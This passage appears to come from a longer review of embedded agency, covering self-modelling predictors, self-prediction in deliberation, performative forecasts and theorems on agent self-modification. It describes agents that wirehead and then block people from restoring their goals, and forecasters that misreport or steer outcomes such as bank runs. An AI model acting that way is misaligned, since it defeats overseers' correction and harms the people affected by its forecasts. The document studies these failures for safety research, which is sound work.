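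The assumption is technical in that the proof needs it to treat future inputs as independent of past modifications. But it also makes a substantial claim about real machines, that reprogramming one leaves no trace its sensors could detect. A rover that has just hit a rock is unlikely to meet that condition.

### An agent that its environment computes

Orseau and Ring go much further and try to do without the separation altogether. They first move the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes the code it will run next, and the environment returns the code that it will actually run, which may be different. At this stage a separate device of unlimited power still does the agent's thinking. They then remove the device and let the environment do the computing too. Separate actions and observations are no longer needed, since the environment can read and write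 the agent's memory directly, and what remains is a sequence of agent states π₁, π₂ and so on. With γₜ for the discount at step *t*, the value of a sequence so far is

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

where the sum runs over the possible next states πₜ. Hibbard's rule had a maximum over actions at each step, and this formula has none. The only maximisation comes before the agent starts running, when somebody picks the initial program π₁, up to a fixed length, with the highest value.

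One of Orseau and Ring's examples is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed local rules. The agent begins as a small block of cells. Utility is 1 while a certain pattern inside the agent, which they call its heart, stays intact, and 0 afterwards. Other patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid and can destroy the heart. The best initial program is the one that keeps the heart intact for the most steps on average, and it may have to learn a good deal about the grid to do so.

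If that program contains a predictor, the predictor is made of cells that a glider can hit, as the argument at the start of this section requires. But the formula has its own predictor, ρ, which isn't made of cells. It is the designer's estimate of how the universe works, and Orseau and Ring suggest treating it as a universal prior biased with all relevant human knowledge. The winning program doesn't have to contain the utility function either, and Orseau and Ring say that only whoever writes the first program exercises genuine choice. The old division has thus moved from the agent to its designer, who has a predictor ρ, a utility function u and a rule for choosing π₁. Nothing that happens on the grid can change ρ. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that the programmers are also part of the environment, but their formula doesn't specify what would happen if the agent's actions reached them.

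They also acknowledge that the framework doesn't explain how an agent should reason about itself. An embedded agent's calculations affect its environment, so it has to take them into account when it works out the consequences of its actions. The framework simply selects the highest-scoring candidate program, which will reason about itself to whatever extent improves its score. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises what Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares found when they tried to work out how such reasoning might go. In one model based on formal logic, an agent that treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment can put off an important task forever if its designer handles this naively.

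The framework is also hard to use. Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight into" ρ, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the framework offers no way to compute ρ because it assumes nothing about what the agent observes. Wyeth and Hutter think the framework captures all the problems of embeddedness but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

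A participant in an online discussion of universal agents proposed a compromise. It starts from a particular computer whose design permits only some changes of state, the legal ones. The utility function scores every possible history of the computer's states, including histories with illegal changes. An agent is an initial state of the computer, and the designer judges it by its expected utility under a prior that gives illegal changes a reduced weight *p*, between 0 and 1. If *p* were 0, the computer could never make an illegal change, and the agent would resemble an AIXI with limited computing power, including its dualism. If *p* were 1, the prior would contain no information about how the computer works, and nobody could write a sensible program for it.

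If p = 0.01, a hypothesis with one illegal change starts with a hundredth of the weight of an otherwise equal rival. Two observations that are each ten times as probable under this hypothesis as under the rival would make their weights equal. Such an agent can rely on its hardware and still discover that something can rewrite it, much as people learn from anatomy that surgery can alter their minds. If p = 0, the hypothesis has zero weight and no evidence can raise it.

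The proposer conceded that the agent will work only if the real physics is close enough to the computer's design. This is a serious limitation, because the program that weighs the evidence for an illegal change runs on the computer that has just undergone one. The designer also has to choose the weight p, as with ρ. A revised version tries to replace p with evidence by conditioning a universal prior on the computer having obeyed its rules for some time before the agent existed, but the designer then has to choose the length of that period.

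### Predictors that can model themselves

The most direct way to embed AIXI is to let it predict its own actions in the same way as its inputs. Wyeth and Hutter analyse this agent, which they call *joint AIXI*. It has a single universal mixture over the sequence of actions and inputs, and it uses its actions as evidence about its environment. They prove that even in one of the simplest environments, where every input repeats the preceding action, the total probability that its predictor gives to the correct inputs falls towards zero for some sequences of actions. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem, because the repeating environment is one of its hypotheses and always keeps some weight.

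The result is less damaging than it sounds, because an imagined adversary chooses the actions in the proof, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose them. They also show that the predictor learns any deterministic environment if the designer rescales its probabilities to add up to 1. But they have no comparable guarantee for environments that involve chance, and joint AIXI's own behaviour still lies outside its hypotheses, which is the underlying problem.

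Reflective oracles remove that trouble. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) introduced them as oracles that answer questions about programs that have access to the same oracle. In Kusum's version, each question consists of a program, a history and a threshold. The oracle answers yes if the program's probability of outputting 1 next is above the threshold and no if it is below. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

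The oracle may answer at random only when the probability in question exactly equals the threshold, and this exception prevents a paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would always output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the random answer is allowed. The oracle also handles programs that may never halt. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever, the oracle behaves as if the probability of a 1 were some definite number between 0.3 and 0.5, and the designer doesn't have to decide how to interpret the remaining 0.2.

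*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) takes as its hypotheses all the environments that a program with a reflective oracle can compute, and constructs a Bayesian mixture that dominates them. For each hypothesis, the mixture gives every sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. Kusum studies a predictor that dominates the whole class and also belongs to it. Any hypothesis computable from this predictor's forecasts is also in the class. Under logarithmic scoring, such a hypothesis can outscore the predictor in total by at most the length in bits of the shortest program that derives it from the forecasts, plus a constant. Kusum also proves that the predictor learns patterns like the repeating inputs, even when no computable process generates the rest of the sequence.

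Kusum's paper is about prediction and contains no agent, but its result applies to the robot with the panel. One hypothesis agrees with the predictor everywhere except that, after an edit, the panel reads 1. The rule describing this exception is short, so the predictor can do worse than the hypothesis by only a few bits, plus the constant, before it forecasts the panel about as well. Modification independence would have ruled out this hypothesis from the start.

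Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles, and a related construction of their own, to build embedded agents, which hold beliefs about whole universes, including their own behaviour. The separation assumption fails in another way for these agents, because a designer who changes the predictor also changes what it has to predict. AIXI's true environment is the same whatever weights AIXI starts with, but an embedded agent's true universe includes its own policy, which depends on how it plans and on its starting weights. Meulemans and colleagues note that one can always write down a conventional agent, certain of a single environment, that behaves in the same way, so prediction and choice remain formally separable.

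Whether these agents would foresee the effects of tampering depends on how they plan. One version searches over all policies and ignores its forecasts of its own behaviour. It would treat "edit the predictor, then take the detour" as an available plan, although the edited robot would cross. Another version plans one step ahead and relies on its self-model to forecast its later actions. If the self-model has learned how the robot behaves with a 1 in its memory, this agent will correctly expect to cross.

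But neither version can undergo the edit. In both, the agent computes an action from its mixture of universes, receives an input and updates the mixture by Bayes' rule, and nothing in the universe can interrupt this cycle. The theorem that the agent's forecasts converge on the truth applies to the mixture, so it does not cover a robot that no longer computes the mixture because its memory has been overwritten.

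Wyeth and Hutter consider AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. They also call it a model of unlimited computation and say it isn't clear how such an agent would treat self-improvement. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning a program can produce successive guesses that approach the oracle's answers, though nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. A physical robot could run that program, but it would have to store the guesses in memory that it might be able to physically reach.

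## When the forecast and the choice depend on each other

An agent's forecasts and choices can depend on each other even when its predictor works perfectly and has never been altered. The agent may have to forecast its own choice, or it may announce a forecast that changes the outcome.

Hibbard's agent never has to forecast its own choice. Its predictor gives the probability of each input after crossing the bridge and after taking the detour, but not the probability of crossing. The embedded agents that Meulemans and colleagues built also assign probabilities to their own choices. Some philosophers think an agent can't rationally do this while it is still deciding.

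### Betting on one's own choice

The philosopher Isaac Levi summed up this thesis as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* distinguishes two versions. On the weak version, a deliberating agent can't assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any option it is choosing among. On the strong version, which Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defend, it can't assign those options any probabilities at all. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi expresses the strong version by requiring the set of permissible probability distributions over the options to be empty. The thesis still allows other people to forecast the agent's choice, and the agent to forecast its own later choices.

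Spohn's main argument, from 1977, starts from the idea that bets reveal probabilities. If someone thinks rain is 45 percent likely, 90 is a fair price for a ticket that pays 200 if it rains. Now suppose someone offers the robot at the bridge a ticket that pays out if the robot crosses. Without a ticket, crossing is worth 1 and the detour 4.

| Ticket | Probability needed to break even | Crossing, with ticket | Detour, with ticket | Should the robot buy? |
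|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 10, pays 14 | 0.71 | 5 | -6 | Yes |
| Costs 1, pays 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | No |

The robot should buy the first ticket, because it can then cross and end up with 5 instead of 4. It should refuse the second, because the best it could then get is 3. But no probability of crossing fits both decisions. Anyone who thought the robot likely enough to cross to buy the first ticket would buy the second as well. On Rabinowicz's reconstruction, a ticket on option A is worth buying whenever

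eu(A) + G > eu(B)

where G is the prize minus the price and B is the alternative. The odds don't appear in this condition. Spohn concludes that an agent has no betting rate for its own options, and therefore no probabilities for them.

Spohn also argued that such probabilities would have no use. The robot compares 1 with 4 and takes the detour, no matter how likely it thought it was to do so. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, agrees and gives the example of someone wondering whether to get out of bed. If she treats the high probability that she will stay in bed as a reason to get up, and this persuades her, the probability falls and her reason disappears.

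Levi's best-known argument is that if an agent predicted its own choices, the theory of rational choice would rule out none of its options. He says that an agent that assigns probabilities to its options must be certain that it will choose rationally, so it regards only the best options as possible. Since an agent can choose only among options it regards as possible, every option open to it is already one of the best.

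### Whether the arguments succeed

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek replies that bets are a poor way to measure a probability when placing the bet changes the event. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop sharply. It doesn't follow that he had no probability for falling asleep before the offer. A hot thermometer changes the temperature of a thimbleful of water, but the water had a temperature before anyone measured it. This seems a sufficient answer to the betting argument, which shows only that one way of measuring probabilities fails.

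Levi's argument assumes an agent that is certain of its own rationality. Hájek points out that a rational agent may lack this certainty, and that even an agent that has it may need time to work out which option is best. Until then, it can give every option some probability. An ideal agent that saw the answer at once wouldn't need to deliberate. Hájek also distinguishes being certain that one won't do something from being unable to do it. He can be sure that he won't drink petrol with his dinner, even though he could.

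Huw Price offers another defence of the thesis, arguing that from the agent's own point of view there is no evidence about what it will choose. According to Hájek, James Joyce argued in 2002 that the agent has better evidence than anyone else, because its own will generates evidence that overrides what onlookers can observe.

The thesis also conflicts with Bayes' rule and van Fraassen's Reflection principle. Someone who gives herself an even chance of ordering red wine tonight would have to lose that probability when she picks up the menu and regain a probability when she orders, without any evidence causing either change. Events linked to the choice are affected too. If the robot is certain that a warning light will come on if and only if it crosses, it can't assign a probability to the light while deliberating.

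Rabinowicz thinks decision theory could mostly survive without probabilities for the agent's own acts, since an agent needs only the probabilities of consequences given each act. But he shows that too many conditional probabilities will imply the probability of the act itself. Suppose an engineer is present in 90 percent of cases where the robot crosses and 20 percent where it doesn't, and the robot crosses in 60 percent of cases where the engineer is present and 4 percent where she is absent. These four numbers imply that the robot crosses in 25 percent of cases. A predictor that learns about the whole world will tend to learn all four.

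An agent may be able to decide what to do even when it is certain what it will decide. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft for the Aristotelian Society, separates the question of whether one will do something from the question of whether to do it. Evidence bears on the first, and reasons for acting bear on the second. In one of her examples, a woman who keeps skipping her morning walk pays neuroscientists for an implant that will make her decide to go at 7:30 each day. She is confident that it will work, but at 7:30 she still has to make the decision. By contrast, if someone has a genetic condition with a 30 percent chance of becoming fatal and nothing they do can affect it, the outcome is uncertain but they have nothing to decide. On this view, deliberation requires that the outcome depend on the decision, which is compatible with knowing what the decision will be.

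An opponent could say that anyone so confident has already decided. Hieronymi answers with the example of a person who trusts her best friend's forecast that she will adopt a child, but hasn't yet come to see the reasons that her friend expects to persuade her. The example is convincing as a description of people, but it probably won't persuade someone who uses "possible" in Levi's technical sense. In *Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2018) argue that the dispute is largely about terminology or about which model of an agent one has in mind. That is easy to believe for a machine. An engineer can store a probability of crossing in one place while a separate routine compares 1 with 4, and the robot does the same thing whether or not the stored number counts as the deliberating agent's own belief. Rabinowicz considers a similar division of the human mind into a module for belief and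 a module for choice.

The dispute matters little for the edit to the robot's memory. White stresses that Spohn's and Levi's arguments apply only to options the agent is considering now. When the robot considers today whether to overwrite its 0.7, it has to forecast a later choice, namely whether the edited robot will cross tomorrow. White gives the example of a person who decides not to phone his mother because he expects to say something cruel once she answers.

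Sometimes a forecast of one's present choice affects which option is better. In the puzzle Death in Damascus, a man knows that Death has predicted whether he will go to Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting for him in that city. The more likely he thinks he is to go to Damascus, the more likely it is that Death is there, and the better Aleppo looks. Brian Skyrms models the man as deliberating by repeatedly adjusting his probabilities of going to each city, which can settle at one half each. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) explains that the probabilities of acts serve as evidence in this model because acts are correlated with states of the world. It also endorses Simon Huttegger's objection that Skyrms departs far from traditional evidential decision theory, since an agent's preferences don't determine whether it hurries or procrastinates.

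Self-prediction breaks part of the separation assumption. If the designer changes the utility of falling from -20 to -5, crossing becomes worth 5.5 and the robot crosses. A good predictor must then change its forecast of the robot's route, and of anything that depends on the route, although nothing about the bridge has changed. Nobody can specify these forecasts without knowing the robot's utility function. But the forecast that the bridge will hold if the robot crosses stays at 0.7, and the choice rule needs only conditional forecasts like this one. In Death in Damascus, conditional forecasts may not be enough, because some decision theories also use the man's probability of going to each city.

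### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A forecast that other people read can have a similar effect. Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run, and the bank's customers read it. If the published probability is below 0.5, the customers stay calm, and the probability of a run is 0.05. If it is 0.5 or more, many of them withdraw their money, and the probability of a run is 0.98.

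Write f(p) for the probability of a run after the newspaper announces p. A fixed point is an announcement that makes itself true, so that f(p) = p. The only fixed points here are 0.05 and 0.98. If the newspaper's owner scores each forecast by its squared error, the error is (1 - p)² when there is a run and p² when there isn't, and the expected error is

E(p) = f(p) · (1 - p)² + (1 - f(p)) · p²

At a fixed point this simplifies to p(1 - p).

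| Announced | Actual probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.098 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.0196 |

Both fixed points are honest forecasts, but the one that causes a run has less than half the error of the one that doesn't. Suppose the owner has forecasting programs in a hundred towns, and half the programs announce 0.05 and the other half 0.98. If the owner keeps the programs with the smallest average errors over many years, those will be the ones that cause runs.

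There are exactly two fixed points because the customers' behaviour changes abruptly at 0.5. A gradual response would normally produce a third in between. An abrupt response can also leave no fixed point at all. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is over 70 percent. Some patients have a 90 percent risk, which extra care would reduce to 20 percent. A forecast of 90 percent is too high because it triggers the extra care, and a forecast of 20 percent is too low because it doesn't. The forecast with the smallest expected error is 70 percent, the highest that doesn't trigger extra care, so under the most accurate predictor these patients don't get the extra care and their risk stays at 90 percent.

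### Why the best-scoring forecast may be false

Without influence on the outcome, squared error rewards honesty. It is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its actual probabilities. Once forecasts affect outcomes, this guarantee fails even where honest forecasts exist. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, have a bank-run example with a gradual response:

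f(p) = p - 1.5 · (p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Announcing either 0.1 or 0.9 gives an expected squared error of 0.09. Announcing 1 makes a run 94.6 percent likely and gives an expected squared error of 0.054. The best-scoring forecast is therefore 1, even though a run isn't certain.

The slope of the expected error explains why:

E′(p) = 2(p - f(p)) + f′(p) · (1 - 2p)

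At a fixed point the first term is zero. The second is zero only if the forecast has no influence there (f′(p) = 0) or if p is exactly one half. Otherwise a small misreport in the right direction reduces the error, because the penalty for misreporting grows with the square of the misreport, while the benefit of a more predictable world grows in direct proportion to it. In the newspaper example f is flat on either side of 0.5, so honest forecasts still score best. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) proves a similar result for every strictly proper scoring rule in a model with two outcomes, again with an exception at one half.

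Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under fairly mild conditions on how outcomes respond to forecasts, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1. For questions with two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can choose a scoring rule that brings the best report as close to the truth as desired. But the penalties then have to vary enormously. The same misreport might cost a forecaster millions near one probability and a few cents near another. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can do this. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses, the distance between the best report's list of probabilities and the true list averaged 0.1. These responses were linear and artificial, so this average is little guide to how large the errors would be in practice.

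### Whether training turns a predictor into an agent

A forecaster doesn't have to find the best-scoring report, however. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "performative prediction" for settings in which a model's predictions change the data it is meant to predict. They distinguished two kinds of solution. A performatively optimal model has the smallest error once we account for its own influence. A performatively stable model has the smallest error on the data its own use produces, if we treat those data as fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues note that for probability forecasts with a strictly proper score, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

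Ordinary retraining can settle only on a stable forecast. Suppose the newspaper announces 0.3 for a while, finds that runs happen 5 percent of the time, and retrains its program on those records. The program moves to 0.05 and stays there, but if it had started at 0.7, it would have moved to 0.98. The starting point determines which forecast it reaches, even though the error is smaller at 0.98. In the intensive-care unit, the same procedure makes the forecast alternate between 90 and 20 percent forever.

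This distinction is central to an argument in the online essay *Predictors as Agents*. The essay describes a hypothetical powerful predictor trained on video of the laboratory where it runs, where researchers consult its forecasts. If one researcher, Bob, reads that Alice will denounce him, he may spread rumours about her and provoke her into doing it. If he reads that she will support him, he may make peace with her. The essay argues that a capable enough predictor would learn how its outputs affect people and would output whichever fixed point it scored best on. It would then behave like an agent whose goal is a predictable world, although nobody had given it that goal.

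The author later withdrew the argument. Suppose the predictor assigns 70 percent to future A and 30 percent to future B, and these forecasts make A happen 70 percent of the time. Training then pushes the forecast for A towards 70 percent, where it already is. If B is easier to predict in detail, training will improve the details of the forecasts about B but won't make B more common. The author still expects some drift towards futures that are simple for the model to learn, but not a search for the most predictable one.

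The correction seems right for a model that learns only by fitting recorded outcomes. Hudson lists other ways steering could arise. A model might search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might keep the most accurate of many models, as the newspaper owner did. A model trained on historical data might behave unexpectedly once its forecasts can influence events. And developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradual adjustment to reduce error. A smaller training error therefore becomes dangerous if some process compares forecasts by the errors they cause, but it isn't dangerous in itself.

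### Setting predictors against each other

One possible remedy is to ask for conditional forecasts. A regulator might ask how likely a bank is to survive under each of two rescue plans, then choose a plan. If the forecast affects the bank only through the regulator's choice, it has no further effect once the plan is fixed. But the forecaster can now influence the choice. Hudson takes an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010) that can be applied to the regulator. Suppose the bank would survive with probability 0.5 under plan A and 0.25 under plan B, and the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the forecaster reports honestly, the regulator picks A and the expected score is -0.69. If it claims that the bank has only a 0.2 chance under A and reports honestly on B, the regulator picks B, where failure is easier to predict, and the expected score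 rises to -0.56.

Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and give each one its own score minus the average score of the others:

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ) - average of s(pⱼ) over the other predictors

A more predictable plan raises everyone's score equally, so the gain cancels out. If two predictors are honest, both get 0 whichever plan the regulator picks. Suppose instead that one reports 0.2 for plan A while the other honestly reports 0.5, and the regulator, acting on the most favourable forecast for each plan, picks A. The honest predictor's expected score is -0.69 and the other's is -0.92, so the honest one gains 0.22 and the other loses the same amount. Overstating the chances of plan B also fails, because the regulator would then pick B and the predictor would be penalised for exaggerating.

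Hudson proves that, with a suitable decision rule, this removes any incentive to influence the choice and lets the decision maker identify the option she prefers. He also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones of this form can do so. The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities and are in equilibrium, so none can do better by changing only its own report. Predictors have a strict incentive to be honest only about the option the decision maker takes, unless she sometimes chooses at random or seeks out disagreements.

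Hudson's experiments used small networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. He trained some of them on the effect their forecasts had on the decision. Their overall accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept improving, even when the two competing forecasts came from the same network with different parts randomly switched off. This is encouraging evidence that zero-sum scoring can work with imperfectly informed predictors, but it isn't a proof. The theorem also wouldn't cover the newspaper, because its readers respond in thousands of separate ways that no single decision maker controls.

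### Forecasts that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed in 2017 that a forecaster should predict what would happen if its forecast had no influence. The newspaper could do this by randomly sealing one forecast in a hundred before anyone reads it and scoring the program only on the sealed forecasts. If the probability of a run without any published forecast is 0.1, the program gets its best expected score by reporting 0.1. It gains nothing from frightening customers, because they never see the scored forecasts.

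Sealing forecasts removes the incentive to steer, but the published forecasts still affect people. If the newspaper prints 0.1, its readers stay calm and the actual probability is 0.05. In a more nervous town, where the probability without a forecast is 0.6, printing that honest figure would raise it to 0.98. Sealed forecasts estimate the probability if nothing is published, whereas readers want to know the probability once the forecast is out. Sealing is therefore most useful when readers' reactions would make little difference.

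It also uses a lot of data, since the newspaper has to produce about a hundred forecasts to get one score. The scores have to stay separate because, if the owner judges the program by its total over many years, a published forecast that keeps the town in permanent panic could make later sealed forecasts easier.

Treating an announcement as an action restores part of the separation assumption. The probability of a run if the newspaper announces p, written f(p), is an ordinary conditional forecast, and one can state it without knowing what anybody wants. But f doesn't determine which p to announce. The evidence supports 0.05 and 0.98 equally well, since either would be accurate if announced, so the choice between them has to depend on something else, which might be the program's starting point, the scoring rule or somebody's preference for solvent banks.

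If the scoring rule determines which fixed point the predictor selects, the predictor is already making choices, with accuracy as its utility function. *Predictors as Agents* describes a system in which one network plans actions using another network's forecasts. A forecaster that selected among fixed points for accuracy could steer the whole system towards predictable outcomes that score badly on the planner's utility function. That part of the essay depends on the argument that its author withdrew, so it applies only where something selects forecasts for the accuracy they bring about. In such a system, replacing the planner's utility function would not remove the predictor's preference for predictable outcomes.

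## Whether an agent would choose to corrupt its own predictor

Whether an agent that can rewrite its forecasts would choose to do so depends on how it scores that option against the others. Suppose the robot can write a 1 over the 0.7 in its memory. This edit is its best option if it scores actions by how good the future will look to it afterwards, but a mistake if it scores them by what will probably happen at the bridge.

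Everitt and colleagues compared ways of calculating value in their self-modification model, where each action also selects the agent's next policy or utility function. They started from Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that any sufficiently intelligent system will protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self pursues the same one. They concluded that the argument works only for agents that calculate value in a particular way.

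### Three value functions

Suppose an agent with history *h* is considering an action *a* that would install a next policy π′ or a next utility function *u*′ in place of the present π and *u*. Write *e* for the input that comes back, γ for the discount factor, and E for the average over possible inputs under the agent's beliefs. V(hae, π) is the value of carrying on from the longer history with policy π choosing the next action. The three rules are:

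Hedonistic: Q(ha) = E[u′(hae) + γ · V(hae, π)]

Ignorant: Q(ha) = E[u(hae) + γ · V(hae, π)]

Realistic: Q(ha) = E[u(hae) + γ · V(hae, π′)]

A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores every step with its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions even if it installs a different one. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts what the policy it installs would do.

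Everitt and colleagues illustrate the hedonistic rule with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent submits the command and then has nothing left to do except stop people from restoring the old function. A realistic agent doesn't submit it, because its current utility function rewards winning and its future self would have no reason to play well after the change.

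Designers who think of an agent as separate from its environment will typically build an ignorant one, since they see no need for it to predict changes to itself. But an agent that knows it can change itself is also ignorant in this sense if its rule for calculating value doesn't use that knowledge.

Learning doesn't count as self-modification in this model, because a policy specifies an action for every possible history. An agent that behaves differently after new evidence is still following its original policy. The robot that overwrites its forecast has replaced its policy, but the robot that inspects the bridge and then crosses has kept its own, since that policy already specified what to do after each possible result.

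### What the theorems prove

The theorem about hedonistic agents needs few assumptions. Utilities in the model lie between 0 and 1, so no future can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 5 if γ is 0.8. A policy that installs the always-1 function at every step reaches this maximum from any history, so it is optimal. The proof doesn't restrict what else the policy does in the world, so the agent may play chess arbitrarily badly. The hedonistic rule as written ignores how a self-change affects later choices, but Everitt and colleagues note that the result also holds for a hedonistic agent that foresees these effects.

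Ignorant agents are provably indifferent to self-modification if their beliefs, utilities and available policies do not depend on past modifications. Under these conditions, the ignorant rule gives exactly the same value to two policies that differ only in which self-modification they make at one point. Depending on how it breaks ties, an optimal ignorant agent may therefore modify itself at any step or not, and it may choose to wreck its own circuits.

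The main theorem concerns an agent whose first policy is optimal under the realistic rule. Each action the agent takes is as good by its original utility function as the action its first policy would have taken, whatever inputs arrive and whatever policies it has installed by then. The agent may change itself, but only in ways that are no worse by that utility function, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

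The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor policy that would act worse after some possible input. It could instead take the same action in the world and keep its present policy. Its beliefs give every possible input a nonzero probability, so the worse successor has lower expected value, and an optimal agent won't choose it. The agent's next policy is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

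Hibbard had proved a similar proposition in 2012. He assumed a constant discount factor, an environment that can neither read nor write the agent's program, and an agent that changes its policy only for a strict improvement, and he showed that such an agent never changes its policy. Everitt and colleagues drop the assumption about strict improvement. This matters because Hibbard's proposition also holds for an ignorant agent, which never modifies itself because it sees no gain in doing so. They show that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes at most harmless self-modifications, whereas Hibbard showed only that some optimal policy makes none. Their result is much more useful for safety, because nobody can be sure how a machine will choose between equally good policies.

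Everitt and colleagues admit that the theorem that realistic agents perform well is nearly tautological. They define performance as expected utility under the original utility function, correctly accounting for self-changes, and the realistic rule maximises that quantity. The expectation is also based on the agent's own beliefs, so a real machine with poor beliefs can achieve perfect performance by this definition while getting bad results in practice.

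They also argue that the theorem extends to less capable agents. The model lets the agent make any modification at any time, and an agent that refuses when it has every opportunity should also refuse when it has fewer. This seems right for deliberate changes but not in general. In the proof, the agent can always take the same action in the world without changing its policy. A rover doesn't have that option if its only way forward is over rocks that may damage its computer.

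### Scoring an edit to the forecast

Everitt and colleagues leave out changes of belief because they hold that policy and utility cover how a modification affects later behaviour and evaluation. Their rules can be extended to the predictor by treating an edit to the forecast as a change of policy when its only effect is on the robot's later choices. The realistic and ignorant rules then apply unchanged.

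The hedonistic rule needs a further change to cover forecasts. Under the original version, an agent judges the future by its later utility function, which stays the same when the robot changes its forecast from 0.7 to 1. The natural counterpart is for the agent to judge the future by its later forecasts. After the edit, the robot will be certain that the bridge is safe and will expect 10 from crossing, so the edit scores 10 under this rule.

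| Plan | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the forecast at 0.7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Write 1 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Write 1 with probability 0.7, otherwise 0 | 8.2 | 4 | 1.9 |
| Inspect the bridge fully | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Inspect, then write 1 regardless | 10 | 8.2 | 1 |

A robot using the ignorant rule expects to take the detour after the edit, while one using the realistic rule expects to cross, which is worth only 1 by today's forecast. Inspection is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 under all three rules, since the robot crosses if the bridge is safe and takes the detour if not. A realistic robot therefore inspects, and would give up as much as 4.2 in utility for the chance to do so.

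A hedonistic robot prefers the edit to the inspection, and would still want to write a 1 after seeing cracks. It also can't distinguish the random edit from an inspection, because each has a 0.7 probability of leaving it certain that the bridge is safe and a 0.3 probability of leaving it certain that the bridge is unsafe. The random edit also satisfies conservation of expected evidence, but the realistic rule scores it only 1.9, because the new forecast is a bad guide for deciding whether to cross.

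The ignorant robot is less safe than the table suggests. It inspects, but it sees no harm in overwriting the result. If no inspection is available and somebody offers it 0.01 to write a 1, it expects 4.01 if it accepts and 4 if it declines. It therefore accepts and then crosses, although by its own earlier forecast the plan was worth 1.01. (Strictly, a payment that depends on the edit is outside the model, in which inputs can't depend on modifications.) A realistic robot would want more than 3 to make the edit, or more than 7.2 if it could inspect the bridge instead.

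The realistic rule does permit some edits, however. The robot crosses only if its forecast is above 0.8, so if it has to choose at once, changing the forecast from 0.7 to 0.75 or to 0 makes no difference, because it takes the detour in every case. But if a full inspection will be possible tomorrow, changing the forecast to 0 lowers the robot's expected utility by 4.2, because a robot that is certain the bridge is unsafe can't learn otherwise. The harm an edit does depends on the choices and evidence still to come, so a robot that overlooks tomorrow's inspection will treat a damaging edit as harmless.

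### Heinisch's agents and the Simpleton Gambit

Heinisch had reached a similar classification in 2012 by imagining an agent that reads its goal from a screen, which may show different goals at different times. Her Agent 1 pursues the goal on the screen now and acts as if it will always pursue that goal. Agent 2 anticipates changes and maximises the utility that the screen will show at each step. Agent 3 judges everything by the goal that will be on the screen at the end.

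Agent 1 corresponds to the ignorant rule and Agent 2 to a hedonistic rule with foresight. Agent 3 is more extreme than either and has no counterpart in the later paper. Heinisch rejected Agent 1 because it plans for opportunities that it predictably won't take, and Agent 3 because it will wirehead whenever it can. She was left with Agent 2 and invited readers to find its flaws.

Heinisch tested her agents on the Simpleton Gambit, which Orseau and Ring introduced in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011) to examine whether agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. The gambit offers an agent maximal utility if it agrees to become a simpleton, a program that takes the same default action forever. Agent 3 accepts because only the final goal counts. Agent 2 accepts if the later gain outweighs the immediate loss. Suppose that accepting lowers its utility by 0.5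 now and raises it from 0.6 to 1 at each later step. Agent 2 then refuses if only one later step remains and accepts if two or more remain. Heinisch compared this to people who choose bliss over the power to pursue their goals, particularly when their prospects are poor.

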